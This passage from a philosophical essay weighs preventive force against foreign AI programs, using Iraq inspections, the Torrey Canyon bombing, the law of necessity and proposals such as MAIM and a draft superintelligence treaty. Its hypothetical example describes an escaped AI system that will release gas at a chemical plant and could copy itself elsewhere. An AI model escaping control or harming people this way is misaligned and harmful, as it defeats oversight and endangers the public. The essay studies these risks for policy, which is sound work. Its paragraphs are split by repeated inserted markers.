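American analysts seem to have made this mistake about Iraq. Saddam had used his Special Security Organization, which protected him from coups, to hide weapons after the Gulf War. Inspectors later wanted to investigate how he had hidden them, which meant examining the organisation itself. American intelligence had penetrated the inspections, and Washington wanted Saddam gone. Saddam refused because he was trying to avoid a coup. Analysts assumed he was hiding weapons, according to a 2006 CIA review that Helfont cites.

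The analysts also misread Iraqi orders to clean up a site before inspectors arrived. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented intercepts of these orders to the United Nations in February 2003 as evidence of a cover-up, but the Iraqis were afraid that inspectors would find traces of a program that had ended years earlier. A guilty government would have given the same orders, so they were much weaker evidence than they appeared.

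A threat of force can make a refusal to be inspected more informative, because a government with a harmless program would normally rather let inspectors in than be bombed. But this is true only if the government expects to be treated better for cooperating. Pauly argues that Iraq cooperated less as its leaders came to believe that sanctions would continue whatever they did. According to Helfont, Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". If a foreign AI company expects to be attacked in either case, it has little reason to reveal its secrets to inspectors.

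Accepting inspection is also evidence. In the version of the example where half the harmless programs refuse, 42 programs accept, and only two of those (about 5%) are dangerous, compared with 20 of all 100 programs. Refusal can raise the government's suspicion only if acceptance would lower it, so a government reasons badly if it treats refusal as proof of guilt and acceptance as a trick. PBS (2004) reported that Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group in its final months, called Iraq's readmission of inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles, though few of the war's supporters took it that way beforehand.

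Even 69% is well below the 90% that Dipert suggests for preventive war, although he would accept weaker evidence against a graver threat. Refusal is also only evidence of danger. If liability depends on the facts rather than the evidence, the staff of the eight harmless programs are no more liable after refusing inspection than before, because refusing did not change their systems. Their refusal might make an attack on them more excusable, but the government would need a different argument to show that they are liable.

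### Breaking a duty to accept inspectors

Iraq had to accept the inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. Pauly writes that a breach would end the ceasefire and legally restore the state of war. The American and British governments defended the invasion on roughly these grounds. Other governments replied that only the Security Council could decide that the ceasefire was over, and it had not voted for an invasion.

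Whoever was right about the law, refusing a required inspection is different from endangering people. Suppose a restaurant owner with a spotless kitchen locks out the health inspector because she dislikes him. The city may close the restaurant, and the inspector may break the lock, but nobody may injure her to prevent food poisoning, because her food wasn't going to make anyone sick.

On Tadros's broad notion of liability, people are liable to the burdens they have a duty to bear. If that is right, Iraq's breach made it liable to be inspected by force, if force was necessary and proportionate. Soldiers might, for example, have escorted inspectors into a locked building. It doesn't follow that anyone could overthrow the government, let alone kill conscripts who had no say in what it hid. If an AI program had promised to accept inspectors and then refused them, the nearest equivalent to forced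 inspection might be breaking into its network to copy its safety records. That would be much easier to justify than a missile strike, provided the intruders did not steal the model.

A state outside any treaty has not promised to accept inspections. The draft agreement on superintelligence would require its members to accept them, but a state that never joined would not breach the agreement by refusing.

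Such a state might still have a moral duty to reassure its neighbours. A man who keeps dynamite in a terraced house owes the people next door some evidence that he stores it safely, even if he never signed an agreement to provide it. People abroad who would die in an AI disaster have a similar claim to evidence from the state. But the neighbours can't insist that the man's business rival search the house when a fire officer would do. A government that refuses to open its own laboratories also has a weak claim to inspect anyone else's, unless its own work is much less dangerous.

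Iraq had already learned that accepting inspectors did not guarantee its safety. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor complex, although its reactors were under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) reports that the Security Council, including the United States, strongly condemned the strike. Israel had some reason for suspicion, because after taking power in 1979 Saddam had ordered his scientists to explore building a nuclear weapon. But Pauly finds that the raid led him to give the program more resources and hide it better. An AI company that saw an inspected rival bombed would probably also conclude that accepting inspectors did not guarantee safety.

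### Responsibility for looking dangerous

Suppose a prankster points a realistic toy gun at a cashier and shouts that he is going to kill her. She shoots him. He was never going to hurt her, but it is hard to believe he has a complaint. The innocent twin in the case of the mistaken homeowner, by contrast, did nothing to make anyone take him for a murderer. Perhaps someone who refuses inspection is like the prankster and has only himself to blame if a frightened government attacks.

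McMahan and Frowe hold the prankster liable to the harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, once the cashier responds, somebody has to suffer, and the prankster is culpable for bringing that about. Ferzan reaches a similar verdict in *The Bluff*, arguing that someone who fakes an attack forfeits as much as a real attacker, just as an insincere promise still counts as a promise.

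Clark (2025) disagrees in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*. On his view, the prankster keeps his right not to be shot but loses the protections that normally come with it. He may not complain, demand compensation or fight back, and nobody may use force against the cashier on his behalf.

This view has the advantage of preserving the idea that nobody is liable to pointless harm. Shooting the prankster averts no threat, so he is not liable under the definition used so far. McMahan and Frowe have to stretch that definition to include a conflict that the prankster's own deception created. But Clark's view leaves the prankster with a strange right, one that he can neither enforce nor complain about when somebody infringes it. The right still binds people who know the truth. If a second cashier can see that the gun is plastic, she must not shoot, however foolish the prankster has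 been. Similarly, an intelligence chief who learns that a foreign AI program is harmless must not let a missile strike go ahead on the ground that the program's director brought it on herself.

One can infer that the comparison with Iraq fits an AI company director who falsely hints that her company can shut down a rival country's power grid. It fits less well if she only refuses to admit inspectors, because she has not deceived anyone and may have a good reason to keep them out.

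*The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (Bolinger, 2020) offers a way to decide when it is fair to hold people responsible for looking dangerous. Bolinger compares two mistakes. In one, a man follows a woman down a dark alley and rushes at her to frighten her, and she tasers him. In the other, a reliable informant wrongly tells a dignitary that a man is an assassin, and the dignitary tasers him when he comes to shake hands. The evidence may be equally strong in both cases, but only the second man seems to have a complaint, since he did nothing that people know to avoid.

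Bolinger explains the difference by a fair social rule for sharing the risk of mistakes. Some behaviour, such as aiming a weapon at somebody, entitles others to assume they are under attack. The rule is fair only if everyone knows that the behaviour has this effect and can normally avoid it without undue burden. Bolinger rules out treating a hooded sweatshirt as a sign of aggression, for example, because people should not have to give up a harmless part of their culture to be safe. The defender must also have made a reasonable effort to get better evidence.

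Refusing an inspection would not meet these conditions today. There is no widely known rule that AI developers who refuse become targets, and opening a laboratory to a hostile government could expose a company's most valuable secrets. Bolinger also points out that a signal loses its meaning if harmless people often send it. If half of all harmless programs refuse inspection, refusal is both a poor signal and weak evidence.

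Iraq comes closer, because after Resolution 1441 it certainly knew what refusing inspections might lead to. Inspections threatened Saddam's hold on power, but a dictator can hardly claim a right to protect himself from coups by putting everyone else at risk. If he was bluffing, he resembled the prankster. If the historians are right that he wasn't, his lies between 1991 and 1995 were still a large part of why nobody believed him when he told the truth.

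By March 2003, however, Iraq had let the inspectors in, and they could have supplied better evidence within months. The invasion therefore seems to fail Bolinger's requirement that defenders look for such evidence.

It is also unclear whether fear of Iraq's weapons was the reason for the war. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the United States invaded mainly to prevent Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes a rival school of scholars who think the war was meant to preserve and extend American dominance. If the rival school is right, the invaders were more like someone who wanted to shoot the prankster anyway than like the frightened cashier.

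A leader's responsibility for making his side look dangerous does not extend to everyone under him. Saddam decided what the inspectors could see, but most of the people who died were ordinary Iraqis. Similarly, the director of an AI program might refuse inspection against her engineers' advice. The engineers would then look dangerous because of what somebody else did, like the man wrongly described as an assassin. If their system is harmless, it is hard to see how her refusal could make them lose any of their rights.

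### What a harmless program could show instead

An AI company might refuse inspectors to protect its trade secrets. Anyone who copied its model could run it without paying for years of research, and even a short description of a training method might help a rival catch up. A state program would also raise concerns about military security. Pauly notes of Iraq that a list of sensitive buildings can also serve as a list of targets. Those running the program might also distrust the inspectors, as Saddam did, particularly if a hostile intelligence service had chosen some of them.

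These reasons are weaker if the program can answer the inspectors' questions without revealing its secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to let inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. A program could also show that it is not training a large new model by limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. For example, if each group of 128 chips had fast internal connections but very slow ones to the outside, the chips could still run an existing model to answer questions in text, but training a new model across many groups would be inefficient. The inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the company's code.

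To find out what the chips had been doing, inspectors could have the program record its work and then repeat part of that work in a data centre that both sides trusted. They could test a finished model inside secure hardware that runs only software both sides have approved, so that the company would not see the details of the tests and the inspectors would not see the model. They could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers, which requires no new technology.

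Most of the technical methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart think that many need years of research and that existing chips may not be secure against a determined state. The methods also would not settle whether a system was safe, because counting chips shows roughly how large a model a program could train, and existing tests cannot reliably establish many of the properties that matter.

Still, better inspection methods would make refusal stronger evidence of danger. If a check exposes almost nothing, few harmless programs have a reason to refuse it, and the government in the earlier example moves from the 31% case towards the 69% case. Programs can also more easily accept inspection without an unfair burden, as Bolinger's rule requires. So a program that rejects a full search but offers a chip count and a test in secure hardware gives its neighbours much less cause for alarm than one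 that rejects everything.

Other countries may fear even an AI system that works perfectly, because of what its owners could do with it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions its models follow, or take steps that would make such an attack difficult or impossible.

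Promises are hard to trust because an aggressive government would make them too, wait until it had the advantage and then break them. A sincere government might also change its mind, or lose an election. Patell and Guest therefore doubt that complete reassurance is possible if other countries are certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it against them. But real governments are unsure about both, so partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

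Some companies already accept partial examination voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access to its staff and records after the break-ins. A foreign government would have limited reason to be satisfied with that, because it did not choose METR, does not get the same access and might not trust an American organisation to assess an American company. It could ask for its own examiner to see the same material under the same conditions. But it would be perverse to treat a company that let in an outside evaluator as more suspect than one that let in nobody.

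### Making governments answer for their mistakes

When the United States presented its evidence to the Security Council in 2003, it had not agreed to any penalty if that evidence proved wrong. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) proposed that governments agree to such penalties in advance. They think preventive war can be justified only within institutions that hold governments to account.

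Under their scheme, a state that wants to use preventive force must first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It then presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees that an impartial body will later investigate whether its claims were accurate and the force it used was proportionate. If the state fails on either count, it faces sanctions. States that opposed the action may also face sanctions if the investigation goes against them. If the Security Council blocks the proposal, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own accountability procedures.

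Under these rules, the Survey Group's findings would have had consequences for the countries that invaded Iraq. If those countries had known this beforehand, they might have given the inspectors a few more months. A government considering a strike on an AI program would likewise have reason to check whether harmless programs often refuse inspection, instead of assuming they don't.

Steven Lee's *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) disputes that preventive force can be justified in this way at all. Rodin would presumably agree, since a vote by other states does not turn someone who has not yet done anything wrong into an attacker. The scheme could lead governments to decide more carefully, but it could not make anyone liable to defensive harm. A strike that destroyed a laboratory would wrong any harmless engineers inside, even if every member of the Security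 Council had approved it.

The scheme also requires powerful states to accept punishment. The United States and China, which lead in AI, can both veto action by the Security Council, and neither seems likely to pay damages because a panel told it to. The alternative is to act through a coalition of democracies, which a Chinese laboratory would probably not see as impartial. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane later returned to the problem of vetoes, this time for humanitarian intervention, and looked for reforms that would allow prompt action without the Council. Speed would matter at least as much with AI, since a developer might finish a dangerous system before the contract was in place.

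Investigating afterwards would be harder too. The Survey Group could search Iraq for chemical shells, and their absence settled the main question. Investigators at a destroyed data centre would have to work out what an unfinished system would have done, perhaps from copies of its records, and they might never know. Even proof that the system was harmless would not show that the government had been wrong to estimate a 30% chance of disaster, because if that estimate were right, seven out of ten such systems would be harmless. The panel would do better to judge whether the government had evidence for its estimate and had looked for more.

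Penalties for opposing a strike are harder to defend. A small country that doubted the evidence might stay silent for fear of sanctions, and the state proposing the attack would lose the independent criticism that Dipert thinks it needs. It would be fairer to penalise a country only for concealing what it knew or misrepresenting the evidence.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about states that use or oppose force, but a similar promise to the state under inspection could make refusal less common. If the Security Council had credibly guaranteed in 1991 that a full confession would end the sanctions, Saddam would have had less reason to burn his records. An AI program is more likely to admit inspectors if the governments demanding inspections have agreed beforehand on what would satisfy them and what they would owe the program if they attacked it anyway.

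## The Torrey Canyon and force against a danger nobody intended

In March 1967, Britain bombed the Torrey Canyon, a foreign oil tanker that was stuck on a reef and leaking, to burn the oil before more of it came ashore. Britain did not need to accuse anybody, whereas the governments that invaded Iraq accused Saddam of hiding weapons.

The Torrey Canyon belonged to a Bermudian company, sailed under the Liberian flag and was carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil from Kuwait to Wales for British Petroleum. Rares (2017) explains in *Ships that Changed the Law* that the captain had to reach port by high tide on the night of 18 March or wait about a week. That morning he found the ship on the wrong side of the Scilly Isles, off the south-west tip of England, and tried to steer past a reef. He had left the ship on autopilot, and the ship did not turn when he ordered it to. A Liberian inquiry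 blamed the accident entirely on his negligence.

About 30,000 tons of oil escaped almost at once. The navy sprayed it with detergents, which killed birds and sea life. Dutch salvage experts insisted they could save the ship, and a British minister said there was "no question" of destroying it. But the salvage failed, and on 27 March the ship broke in two. Nobody was on board the next day when British aircraft dropped 28 tonnes of bombs on it, about a quarter of which missed. The aircraft also dropped petrol and napalm. High tides put out the fire, so the aircraft came back the following day.

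No other state protested. Britain offered no legal justification, saying only that the danger was extreme and everything else had failed. It was unclear whose law applied because, as The Spectator (1967) noted, some countries thought territorial waters ended three miles from shore and others six.

The owner had not agreed to the bombing. When a Colonel Wooton claimed damages for plants and animals that the oil had killed on an island he leased, the owner's lawyers replied that the bombing had released most of the oil. Rares writes that nearly all of it had leaked before the bombing began, so the lawyers were probably wrong. If so, the bombing cannot have achieved much. The oil polluted 120 miles of Cornish coast and 50 miles of French coast.

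Britain might have burned far more oil by bombing the ship on the first day, but it would have destroyed a ship that the experts thought they could save. A government that tries every gentler method first may find that force no longer does much good. Such a delay would be a serious problem with an AI system that could copy itself to other computers in the meantime.

### Harming people who keep their rights

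Nobody needs to be liable for a lesser-evil justification to apply. To see how it differs from a liability justification, suppose a houseboat is heading down a flooded river towards a crowded footbridge. It will knock the bridge down and drown everyone on it unless a crane driver drops a load of bricks on the boat, which will sink it and kill the owner. In one version, the owner is steering at the bridge because he wants to murder the people on it. In the other, the flood snapped his ropes while he slept. (On the causal account he is liable even when asleep, so the comparison assumes that one of the other accounts is right.)

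Only the sleeping owner keeps his right against being killed. The crane driver may therefore kill the murderous owner to save one person, but she may kill the sleeping owner only if this saves considerably more than one. Killing him to save two people would save a net one life, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a small benefit isn't enough to override someone's right. There is no agreed ratio of people saved to people killed. Many people would turn a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, while Bazargan's figure was ten to one.

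The crane driver can weigh each murderer's death separately, as with Rodin's fifty villains. But if three people are asleep on the boat, she has to add their deaths together. If she must save five people for each sleeper she kills, she would need to save 15.

She also has to consider everyone else her action affects. If the wreck would block the river and flood a village, the murderous owner would be just as liable, like the villain who was also a surgeon. But she might not be justified in infringing the sleeping owner's right.

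It also matters that the crane driver is aiming at the boat. The owner's death is a side effect, since she would be glad if he swam to safety. Rodin notes that we are extremely reluctant to let anyone kill an innocent person intentionally as the lesser evil.

Afterwards, the sleeping owner's family has a claim to compensation, unlike the murderous owner's family. But it would be odd to make the crane driver pay, who gained nothing. The people on the bridge gained most, so perhaps they or their city should pay.

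Most philosophers who discuss whether anyone can have a duty to kill an innocent person to save several others think nobody can. Frowe disagrees. She thinks the person at a trolley switch must normally save the larger group, and she sees no good reason to exempt cases that involve killing an innocent person from the general duty to rescue people. If she is right, a government that could safely stop a runaway AI system might have a duty to do so, even if only foreigners were in danger.

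### Necessity in international law

International law has a similar justification, called the plea of necessity. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, included it in its 2001 articles on when states are responsible for breaking their obligations. Self-defence depends on what the other state has done, but a state can plead necessity against one that has done nothing wrong.

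Article 25 makes the plea hard to use. The state must be protecting an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and breaking its obligation must be the only way to do so. If another lawful way exists, the state must use it, even if it costs more. The state must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. It also cannot plead necessity if the obligation rules the plea out, or if the state substantially contributed to the danger.

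Hungary pleaded necessity to justify abandoning a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia on the Danube. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected its argument, partly because Hungary could have dealt with the environmental risks in other ways and had helped cause the situation. But the court said that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. The Commission adds that some scientific uncertainty is acceptable, provided the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. A government could therefore plead necessity for acting months before an AI disaster, but not if the chance of disaster was only 1%.

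Under Article 26, no plea can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside, such as the bans on genocide, torture and aggression. Article 27 says that the state must meet its obligation again once the emergency is over, and leaves open whether it must pay for the damage it did. Without the possibility of compensation, a state could make an innocent neighbour bear the cost of the state's protection.

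In the debate recorded in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1618th meeting* (1980), several members wanted a stronger rule on payment. The chairman, Christopher Pinto, thought the duty to compensate clearly remained even if necessity meant that the act was not wrongful. His position is very close to the philosophers' view that the crane driver acts rightly but the sleeping owner's family should still receive something.

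The Commission's commentary on Article 25 cites the Torrey Canyon as an example of necessity and describes the bombing as successful, which overstates the result, given how much oil reached the beaches. The case is a fairly weak legal precedent because Britain never pleaded necessity, and other states had little reason to object to the bombing of a broken ship that was polluting their coasts too. In the 1980 debate, Francis Vallat mentioned the case as one in which a state might have two separate grounds for saying it had done nothing wrong.

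### Whether necessity can excuse an armed attack

The Commission treats the Torrey Canyon as lying outside British waters, but the tanker was not in Liberian territory either. A data centre is normally inside another country, so destroying it raises a question about using force on that country's territory that bombing the tanker did not raise.

In an older but closer case, British forces crossed into the United States in 1837 and destroyed the Caroline, a ship carrying men and supplies to rebels in Canada. Lawyers usually discuss this as a case of self-defence, but the Commission thinks it was about necessity. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need that left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". However, the case came long before the United Nations Charter prohibited states from using force against one another.

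Because aggression breaches a peremptory norm, necessity cannot excuse it today. The dispute is about force too limited to count as aggression. One member of the Commission, Ushakov, gave the example of people who must cross a border to fight a fire near it, and few would call them aggressors. But another member, Sahovic, stressed that it was important to exclude the use of force from the plea of necessity, even when it falls short of aggression. The final commentary says that Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that other rules, including those on force, already regulate. It does not decide whether states may intervene abroad to prevent atrocities.

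The members had good reason to worry that states would abuse a plea of necessity. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. Pinto doubted that necessity was an objective condition and thought it might be more like a state of mind. A frightened government could easily believe that bombing a rival's laboratory was the only way to survive.

Necessity therefore seems a poor legal basis for a missile strike on foreign soil. It is a better basis for a cyberattack that only switches off some computers, though lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force. But the moral justification does not depend entirely on the legal one. If a missile strike were the only way to save a city, it could be the lesser evil despite being illegal. The damage to the general ban on force would be one of the harms to count against it.

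### An empty data centre and a full one

None of these sources discusses AI, but their principles are easy to apply to an example. Suppose a system has escaped its developer's control and is running in a data centre abroad. In three hours it will open the valves at a chemical plant in a neighbouring country, and the gas will kill 400 people. Nobody can reach the system's developer or evacuate the area in time, and the local authorities cannot cut the data centre's power. The data centre is empty, and the neighbouring country can destroy it with a missile, which will do $200 million of damage.

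That is $500,000 for each life saved, and the government surely may fire. It doesn't have to find out whether the developer was malicious, careless or unlucky. Like the river researchers, a developer that could not have foreseen the danger would still have to give up its computers. On the facts described, the only difficult question left is the legal one about using force on foreign soil.

Now suppose it is two in the afternoon and there are 20 people inside who cannot get out. If none of them is liable, their deaths need a lesser-evil justification. The missile would save 20 people for each person it killed, which is enough even at Bazargan's ten to one. But if the gas would kill only 100 people, the ratio would be five to one, and the strike would no longer meet that standard. If all 20 were fully culpable, by contrast, the government might be permitted to kill them to save a single person.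 (For staff who are only slightly responsible, partial liability would give an answer somewhere in between, as with the careful driver.)

In reality, the people inside would probably not all be equally at fault. Suppose three of the 20 are engineers who knowingly let the system escape, and the other 17 are technicians and cleaners who knew nothing about it. If the engineers are liable to be killed, the government has to justify only 17 deaths as the lesser evil. If it must save ten people for each of those deaths, it would have to save 170 people instead of 200. So proving that the engineers were at fault would not help the government very much, because most of the people it would kill are innocent.

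The absence of liability also affects how long the government should wait. Suppose the gas will escape at three in the morning, 400 people are in danger again, and all 20 staff go home at midnight. Waiting until midnight would spare the staff, but there is a 5% chance that the system would copy itself elsewhere first and the 400 people would die. On average, 20 people would die if the government waited, the same number as if it struck now. An equal average death toll doesn't justify killing 20 people who have done nothing to lose their rights. If the government may kill one such person only to save at least ten others, it should wait unless the chance of losing the 400 is at least 50%. It would not have to accept nearly as large a risk to spare 20 murderers.

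If the danger itself is uncertain, the government must also allow for the chance that the strike will save nobody, as in the expected-deaths example about 100 AI programs.

### Why fault still matters

When the target is an empty building, a government can stop the danger first and look for fault later. Britain took the same approach to a wrecked oil tanker, the Torrey Canyon, in 1967. It decided to bomb the ship ten days after the accident, but took more than two years to settle who should pay.

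Under English law at the time, the British government had to prove negligence to recover its costs from the owner. The wreck had sunk, so there was no ship to seize, and the owner was beyond the reach of English courts. In July 1967 a British lawyer and a court bailiff caught the Lake Palourde, another of the owner's tankers, in Singapore harbour and fixed a warrant to its mast. The owner's insurer posted an $8.4 million bond to get the ship released. In November 1969 the owner settled with Britain and France for £3 million, which did not cover their losses.

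The town of Southport in north-west England had fared worse in a similar case in the 1950s, when it received no compensation. Rares describes how a small tanker ran aground after its steering failed, and the master released 400 tons of oil to save the ship and crew, polluting Southport's beach. The judge, Patrick Devlin, ruled that necessity excused the master and that the town had not proved negligence. The House of Lords eventually agreed. That outcome is hard to accept if the release was a lesser evil, because the town had done nothing to lose its right to a clean beach.

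Fault should similarly affect who pays for the $200 million data centre. If the building belongs to a company that rents computers to anyone and had no reason to suspect the system, that company should not bear the loss. If the developer was reckless, the developer should pay. If nobody was at fault, the country whose people the missile saved has a strong reason to pay, since it benefited. But if governments compensated every target regardless of fault, a reckless developer could be paid for losing the computers with which it had endangered everyone.

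Fault also affects which option a government may choose. In a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man can escape a murderer by pushing him off a ledge, which will break the murderer's leg, or by jumping off it himself and breaking his own arm. The broken leg is the greater harm, but he may push the murderer, because harm to someone who is liable counts for less. Suppose the neighbouring country could also save its people by closing the chemical plant, at a cost of $150 million. If the AI developer owned the data centre and was reckless, the country could reasonably make it bear the larger loss. If nobody was at fault, the country should close its own plant, because that does less damage and infringes nobody's rights. (Article 25 is stricter, and would require the country to close the plant in either case.)

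Some philosophers think that fault affects even how much harm we may do to bystanders. On a view that the encyclopedia attributes to Suzanne Uniacke, preventing a wrong is itself valuable, so we may injure more innocent people to save victims from an arsonist's fire than from one that lightning started. This seems doubtful, because a neighbour who will lose a leg in the rescue has the same claim to keep it in either case.

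Governments can, however, agree on who should pay without proving fault each time. The Torrey Canyon led to a 1969 convention that makes tanker owners pay for oil pollution even if they were not negligent, with a few exceptions and up to a limit. A second convention that year, which *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* traces to the same accident, allows coastal states to act against ships on the high seas after accidents that threaten serious oil pollution.

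AI companies could accept a similar rule, under which a developer whose system escapes must pay for the damage and for stopping the system. Burri thinks we lack this kind of generally known rule when we ask careful people to absorb the harm they threaten. With the rule in place, a blameless developer would have less reason to complain about losing its computers. But its staff would not have agreed to be killed, so a government that wanted to bomb an occupied data centre would still need to know who was inside and what they had done.

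## Proposals to stop foreign AI programs and what they assume about fault

Three American texts published since 2025 discuss how states might stop AI programs in other countries, by force if necessary. In all three, a program becomes a target mainly because of what it could do, with little attention to whether anyone working on it is at fault.

### What makes a program a target

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting to be destroyed in return. A state racing for superintelligence would likewise have to expect its rivals to wreck its program, whether by secretly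 corrupting training runs or by bombing data centres.

The main argument for these proposals, quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. These two dangers are very different for liability. A system that escapes can kill people without any further human decision, like Rodin's machine after someone has pulled the lever. If the rival keeps control, its leaders still have to decide to attack, like the jealous husband who has not yet read the letter. On Rodin's view, nobody may use force against them merely because they will soon be able to do terrible things.

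A rival that kept control of its AI might also be less dangerous than advocates of stopping it fear. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable all of a state's nuclear weapons before the state noticed. States can keep their launch systems off outside networks, and an incomplete attack could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. But this would reassure only countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that does.

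*Superintelligence Strategy* refers to a state's "aggressive bid" for dominance, which suggests that the target is at fault. Yet the paper's argument about survival applies equally to a state that wants superintelligence only to cure diseases.

A prediction that states will sabotage each other does not justify sabotage. However, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME by the originators of MAIM, also recommends MAIM as a policy. It calls on the United States to make clear that a rival's "destabilizing AI project" will provoke retaliation. Such retaliation is defensive only while the project is still dangerous.

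Sabotage under MAIM is also harder to justify because the country carrying it out may be running a dangerous program itself. Suppose two countries each run a program with an independent 10% chance of causing a global disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If the first country sabotages the second's program, the chance falls to 10%. But it would fall just as far if the first country shut down its own program, which would infringe nobody's rights. The first country has a much better case for force if it has offered to stop its program and the second has refused to do the same.

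The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more concerned with the balance of power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. One of the nine recommendations in its summary is that American policymakers rehearse how, and at what point, the United States might step in to prevent China from building AGI.

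Press accounts made the proposal sound more belligerent. The Star (2026) ran the headline *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first*. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the CNAS author, Jacob Stokes, as writing that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. But a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Stokes wants the government to plan for strikes, which is different from recommending them.

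Either the United States or China could be the laggard state. American companies are currently some months ahead, so by this reasoning China has more cause to sabotage them than the United States has to sabotage Chinese companies.

A country does not pose an unjust threat merely by overtaking its rivals. If it develops AGI first, it may become richer and more influential, and its rivals may suffer for it, but that does not justify attacking it, just as losing customers to a better shop does not justify burning it down. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. It lists loss of control among the ways AGI could affect the rivalry between the United States and China, but it also advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Copying the system would make sense as a response to Chinese power, but it would be a poor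 response to the danger that nobody could control it.

An earlier exercise suggests that fear of falling behind makes people more willing to intervene. *Infinite Potential*, published in October 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, describes participants discussing what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity were inclined to recommend action against China's AI progress. If such people made the decision, they might attack a program that endangered nobody.

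*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is mainly about loss of control. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require permission for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

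Article XII of the draft authorises "Protective Actions" to stop a program that breaks the rules. States must have credible evidence, act only as a last resort and keep the action proportionate. They must also explain it publicly and submit to a review. The last-resort and proportionality conditions correspond roughly to necessity and proportionality in the ethics of self-defence, and the review resembles the investigation that Buchanan and Keohane proposed for preventive wars. None of the conditions requires the developers to be at fault.

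This omission would not matter if the drafters relied only on a lesser-evil justification. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. But under a lesser-evil justification, states would have to count engineers' deaths as fully as those of people living nearby, and compensate the families.

### Presuming that a developer wants superintelligence

Governments can count chips more easily than they can find out what a company's directors want. Under Article II of the draft, states are therefore to assume that anyone who exceeds the agreement's limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence.

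Criminal law contains similar presumptions. In Singapore, a court presumes that someone carrying more than two grams of heroin intends to sell it unless he proves otherwise. If he meant to use it all himself but cannot prove this, the court will treat him as a dealer even though he never planned to sell any.

Suppose a company trains a model to design antibiotics without permission, using 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the drafters estimate is half of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. If the system can only design antibiotics, the company's staff threaten nobody, and presuming that they want superintelligence does not make them liable to be killed.

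Such cases could be common, because the drafters set the limits low. They reason that nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous, and that setting the limits too high would be far worse than setting them too low. This is a good argument for a cautious limit, but such a limit also means that many programs that exceed it could be harmless.

Breaking the rule could still make the company liable to a smaller loss. A city can stop someone from building a house without a permit, even if the house is sound. The builder knew the rule and could have applied for a permit. A developer in a member country would likewise have fair warning, which Bolinger requires before we hold people responsible for looking dangerous. It would have little basis to object if inspectors shut down its computers until they found out what it was training.

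A company in a country outside the agreement has a stronger complaint. The draft would let only members carry out supervised AI work or own chips that could lead to superintelligence. The company could not apply for permission unless its government joined, and the company may have no influence over that decision.

Even if the presumption is correct, it does not establish fault. The drafters note that some actors may wrongly think a recklessly built superintelligence would be beneficial. These actors are trying to build superintelligence, but they do not intend to hurt anyone. On the culpability account, their liability depends on whether they recognised the danger and had a good enough reason to accept it. On the responsibility account, they may be liable if their system would do harm, even if their beliefs are sincere.

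A company that wanted only a better programming assistant but was about to produce an uncontrollable system would endanger other people just as much as one aiming at superintelligence. Whether its staff are liable depends on what the system would do and what they had reason to expect. The presumption in Article II is more useful for deciding which programs to inspect or shut down than for deciding whom a state may kill.

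### Whether a company or a state can be liable

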